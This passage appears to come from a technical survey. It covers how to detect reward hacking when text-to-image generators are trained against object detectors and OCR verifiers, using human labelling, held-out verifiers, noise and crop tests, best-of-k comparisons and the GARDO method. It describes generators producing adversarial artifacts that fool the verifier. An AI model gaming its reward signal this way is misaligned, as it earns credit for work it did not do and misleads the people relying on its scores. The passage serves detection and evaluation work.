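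Asking a separate question about each part of the prompt shows where the verifier went wrong. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators labelled 600 images by answering one yes/no question for each object and each statement. An image passed only if every answer was right.

The wording of the question matters most for adversarial artifacts, because someone asked "Is there a tie in this picture?" may decide that a blotch of stripes is probably the tie. A safer method is to outline the detector's box and ask people what is inside it before revealing the prompt. If they say "stripes" and the detector labels it "tie", the image is an adversarial artifact. If they say "a broken racket", the box contains a malformed object.

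For a text reward, people can type exactly what they see in the image, and the program can score their version with the same edit-distance formula it uses for the OCR output. Any difference between the two scores then comes from the reader, not the scoring rule. The test should include a separate question about misshapen letters, because people also tend to read a broken N as an N.

A labelled sample of practical size can miss rare adversarial artifacts. If one accepted image in 1,000 is an artifact, a sample of 500 will contain none about 61% of the time. Finding none in 500 therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

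### A hypothetical estimate of false accepts

The following example uses acceptance rates from Zhang and Liu's results under the strict rule. The human confirmation rates are invented because nobody has published human labels for these models.

| Share of all images | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 0.51 | 0.91 | +0.40 |
| Accepted and confirmed by people | 0.51 × 0.96 = 0.49 | 0.91 × 0.90 = 0.82 | +0.33 |
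| Accepted but wrong | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.07 |

With a for the acceptance rate and c for the share of accepted images that people confirm, the part of the gain that consists of false accepts is

[a_after(1 − c_after) − a_before(1 − c_before)] / (a_after − a_before).

Here that is 0.071/0.40, or about 18%. The estimate needs a fairly large sample. With 500 labelled images from each model, the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 24%, and with 100, from 3% to 32%. Both intervals assume the labelled images are independent, so the sample should cover many prompts.

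The calculation leaves out correct images that the verifier rejects. Suppose people would accept 40% of the rejected images from each model. The share of correct images then rises from 0.69 to 0.86, a real improvement of only 0.17. The other 0.23 of the apparent 0.40 gain comes from changes in the verifier's errors, more from a drop in false rejects (0.16) than from additional false accepts (0.07).

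A figure of 40% is plausible. Of the original model's images, 13% fail the strict rule only because they contain extra objects. That is about a quarter of its rejected images. For the trained model, under 3% of all images fail for this reason alone. In the *EPIC* audit mentioned earlier, GPT-5.5 accepted an even larger share of GenEval's rejects, though for a different generator. The team should therefore label some rejected images too.

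Those extra labels also show how often the verifier accepts incorrect images. Under the same assumptions, it accepts 6% of the original model's incorrect images and 63% of the trained model's. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because training removes the mistakes that the verifier catches and leaves the ones it misses.

The confirmation rate can also fall without the generator having learned to fool the verifier. Suppose people confirm 98% of accepted single-object images and 85% of accepted spatial relations, both before and after training. If the trained model passes many more relation prompts, its overall rate falls even though the rate for each skill is unchanged. Calculating the estimate separately for each skill avoids this problem.

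### Held-out verifiers

A held-out verifier can score every image, which people can't. The most useful comparison is between its gain and the training verifier's gain. If the training verifier's pass rate rises by 40 points and the held-out verifier's by 38, there is little sign of a trick that depends on the training verifier. If the held-out verifier's rises by only 20, the team should look at the images on which the two disagree. Some of the disagreements will be the held-out verifier's mistakes, so people need to label a sample of these images.

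The second verifier should differ in both architecture and training data. In the patch experiments, an invented object made to fool one detector usually failed to fool another, but it succeeded much more often when the two shared a feature extractor. The scoring rule should also differ, because in LoGo's case duller colours could raise the score with either depth model.

One held-out verifier may not be enough to distinguish a fooled verifier from a better image. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* reports results on one benchmark using two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B, to answer the same questions. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with selecting from many images, cites evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models.

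### Why agreement can be weak evidence

A second verifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which can happen when both are trained on the same photographs. In the example, 90% of the trained model's accepted images are correct. If a held-out verifier accepts 95% of those correct images and only 5% of the first verifier's false accepts, 99.4% of the images that both accept are correct. If it shares most of the first verifier's mistakes and accepts 80% of the false accepts, the figure is only 91.4%.

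Adding more verifiers helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language models that judge text. They express the value of n judges as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 judges. Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing companies. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller open model's was only 0.07.

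*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, use the same architecture or are more accurate. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset that all 32 judges got wrong, and noted that some items may be harder for everyone. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one dataset, but they could not identify the cause.

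These studies concern text, so their reasoning applies to object detectors but their correlations don't. The broken rackets are a likely example, since a second detector trained on ordinary photographs would probably accept them too.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. The human-labelled images from the first test can serve as that set. The set should include images from the trained model, since two detectors may make unrelated mistakes on ordinary pictures and still be fooled by the same artifact. The team should also count each image once in its statistics, no matter how many verifiers score it. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a difference was significant only when every judge's vote was treated as an independent observation.

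### Noise, compression, cropping and resizing

Many adversarial patterns depend on exact pixel values, so a small change to the image can destroy them, whereas a real tie usually remains recognizable. A team can test for this as follows:

1. Take accepted images from both models, matched by prompt, size of the detected object and the detector's confidence.
2. Make several copies of each. Add faint random noise to one, compress another as a JPEG at fairly high quality, crop a few per cent from the edges of a third, and shrink a fourth slightly and enlarge it again.
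3. Run the same verifier on the copies and record how many it still accepts.
4. Subtract the original model's failure rate from the trained model's.

If 4% of the original model's accepted images fail after compression and 15% of the trained model's do, the 11-point difference should be investigated. The matching in the first step matters because a detection just above the threshold can disappear after any small change, and large objects on plain backgrounds probably survive noise better than small ones in cluttered scenes. Without matching, a trained model that produces simpler images could look safe even if some of them contained fragile patterns. Crops also need care because cutting off an object at the edge changes the correct count.

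Nobody seems to have published this test for generators trained against detectors or text readers. The closest work is Kim and Sim's sharpness measurement, but it uses the most harmful small change instead of ordinary noise, and it concerns a model of human preference. They mention averaging over random noise, which would be closer to the test above, but did not try it.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade robot videos, shows why the original generator's images are needed as a control. The study added random noise to ordinary camera frames before scoring them. One CLIP-based scorer's average score rose from 0.57 to 0.60 with mild noise and returned to 0.57 with stronger noise. A verifier's scores can evidently rise or fall even on images that nobody has optimized.

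Passing this test is only weak evidence that an image is correct, so failures are more informative than passes. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker would probably still work after a slight crop. The cat fur on a mouse, the misspelled "sixx" above the turtles and a broken racket should survive too. Generator training may also favour robust tricks, because many verifiers shrink an image before analysing it, and a pattern too fine to survive that step never earns a reward.

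### Reward against a separate quality score

A team can score saved versions of the generator for both reward and image quality, then plot quality against reward. With reward on the horizontal axis instead of training time, the team can compare a fast method with a slow one at the same reward. If quality falls as reward rises, the plot also shows how much reward the team could keep by stopping earlier.

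If training added LoRA matrices, a team with only the final weights can scale the matrices down to get intermediate models. Zhang and Liu did this with Flow-GRPO's released model. With the matrices at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full strength, the model got spatial relations right in 16, 33, 59, 86 and 94% of images, according to the detector. These intermediate models may not match the ones that training passed through, so the method can't show when a problem began.

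Some quality scores don't reliably detect malformed images. In the paired test by Hong and colleagues, DeQA preferred the clean image to the malformed one 51% of the time, and MANIQA, another image-quality network, did so only 39% of the time. Either score could stay level during training while rackets became malformed. Hong and colleagues' own artifact grader did better on the pairs, and its scores did not rise meaningfully when they trained on any of the four ordinary rewards. It would be sensible to test a quality score on a few hundred labelled pairs before relying on it, even if it averages several networks, as the "gold score" in *GRPO-Guard* does.

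Some changes are visible only by comparison. A pale background looks fine alone, but if the original model drew a kitchen for the same prompt and seed, the trained model has lost background detail. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* therefore checks for garbled text and also compares the trained model's image with the frozen original's. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* has a vision-language model answer four yes/no questions about every image to detect recurring visual features that the prompts didn't request.

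Image quality can fall even when the verifier is right. FLUX.1's flat drawings, for example, still contained the requested objects. The verifier can also be wrong without a fall in quality, since a small patch that the detector mislabels as a tie may not change the quality score.

### The best of k original images

This test measures how much of the gain from training can be matched by selecting among the original model's images. For each prompt, the verifier picks the highest-scoring of k images from the original model, and researchers compare that image with one from the trained model. Selection matched training with a handful of images for most skills but not for spatial relations (see the section on GenEval). Over all prompts, selection recovered 59% of Flow-GRPO's gain with 4 images, 73% with 8 and 85% with 32. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites a similar result for another generator,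 SANA 1.5, which reached 0.96 on GenEval when a vision-language model chose among its images.

If selection recovers the whole gain, the score is not evidence that training created a new kind of image. But the selected images can be false accepts. Suppose the original model never draws a prompt correctly, and one in 100 of its images fools the verifier. A set of 32 images then has a 28% chance of containing at least one false accept, which the verifier will choose.

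The risk grows with k. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that a larger sample makes it easier to find outputs that exploit a flawed reward model. In language models, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance under this kind of selection commonly rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Testing the verifier on single images in advance doesn't remove the problem, because its error rate on ordinary images doesn't apply to the ones a search selects.

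So people should also label the selected images. Suppose the best of eight images from the original model passes the verifier as often as a single image from the trained model, but people confirm 95% of the selected images that pass and only 85% of the trained model's. Training has then added false accepts that selection did not. If people confirm 85% of both, the false accepts probably come from the verifier's ordinary errors, and a better verifier would help both methods.

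### Variety across seeds

The team can measure variety as Zhang and Liu did, by generating eight images per prompt and averaging the DINOv2 distances between all pairs. In their results, the average distance fell for every skill, most sharply for spatial relations, from 0.39 to 0.22. The team should repeat the calculation with only correct images, because the average also falls when training eliminates varied mistakes.

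Variety doesn't measure correctness, because 24 different kinds of nonsense score higher than the same correct layout on every seed.

Low variety reduces how much evidence the other tests provide. If eight images for one prompt are nearly identical, labeling all eight gives little more information than labeling one. By the formula for correlated judges, eight images whose labels have a correlation of 0.5 count as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent images. Labeling one image from each of 500 prompts is therefore better than labeling ten from each of 50.

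### GARDO

Some of these measurements can also guide training. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between graders to decide which images should receive a KL penalty. The paper argues that an ordinary penalty slows learning because it applies to every image, including those with accurate rewards.

**Selective regularization.** For each image, the program calculates a win rate w under each grader, which is the share of other images in the batch that it beats. It then computes

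U = w(training reward) − average of w(Aesthetic Score) and w(ImageReward).

At first, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest U, and the program adjusts that share slightly during training. Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on the OCR reward but only 10% on Aesthetic Score and 20% on ImageReward. Its U is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.15, which gives 0.80, so the penalty probably applies. An image that also does well on the other two scores avoids it.

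The penalty normally measures how far the model has moved from the original model, which serves as the reference. GARDO replaces this reference with a copy of the current model when the distance passes a small threshold or after 100 updates, whichever comes first. The penalty therefore limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move.

The program's diversity term uses DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, to measure the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies only positive advantages by this distance, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual. An image with an advantage of +1.5 and a distance of 0.3 has its advantage reduced to 0.45, while a near-copy with the same advantage and a distance of 0.05 has it reduced to about 0.08.

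He and colleagues call U the "uncertainty" of the reward, but it doesn't measure whether the verifier is unsure or wrong. Neither auxiliary score specifically checks the requested property, and Aesthetic Score doesn't use the prompt. The penalty can therefore fall on a dull picture with a correctly spelled sign and miss an attractive picture with a false tie. The gate targets high-scoring images that look bad, which is reasonable for protecting quality but unreliable for finding false accepts.

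Under this formula, the two auxiliary scores mostly determine U when many images tie for the detector's top score. If 90% of a batch gets full marks, for example, none of those images can beat more than 10% of the others. The penalty then falls on the least attractive images, including some that the detector rejected.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training did not use PickScore, CLIPScore or HPSv3. The runs took 2,000 steps with the GenEval reward and 600 with the OCR reward, unless the table gives another number.

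| Reward | Method | Training reward | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| | Ordinary KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| | GARDO without diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
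| OCR | Original model | 0.58 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| | No KL penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| | Ordinary KL penalty | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| | GARDO, 1,400 steps | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.0 |

At the same GenEval score of 0.95, GARDO kept much more image quality than training without a penalty, according to all three held-out scores, though HPSv3 still fell from 9.70 to 9.27. The ordinary penalty gave better PickScore and HPSv3 results, but at a GenEval score of only 0.81. Liu and colleagues had reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty, so GARDO's main advantage over it may be speed.

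GARDO also did better than unpenalized training on the task that wasn't rewarded. Training with the GenEval reward raised the OCR score from 0.58 to 0.68 with GARDO, but only to 0.60 without a penalty. With the OCR reward, the unpenalized model's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52, while GARDO's rose slightly to 0.65. After 1,400 steps, GARDO's GenEval score had slipped to 0.60 and its HPSv3 score had also declined, which fits the concern that a moving reference allows slow drift.

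The diversity figures are less independent because DINOv3 was used both in training and to measure diversity. He et al. also report Aesthetic Score and ImageReward as "unseen" metrics, although the gate uses both. The generator never received either as a reward, but images that scored badly on them were more likely to be penalized. With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell from 21.8 to 14.6. Without a penalty, diversity fell further, to 11.8.

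In another experiment, He and colleagues trained models on prompts for one to nine objects and tested them on prompts for ten. By an automatic count, the original model produced ten objects 1% of the time, the model trained without a penalty 28%, and the model trained with GARDO 38%. If the automatic count is right, this is good evidence that the trained models learned something general about counting, but detectors are most likely to merge or split objects in crowded scenes.

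All these results are automatic scores or sample pictures, so they don't show whether GARDO changes the share of false accepts. Replacing GARDO's two auxiliary scores with a second object detector would make the gate respond to disagreement about the requested content. But that detector would no longer be held out, so the team would need another one for the final test.
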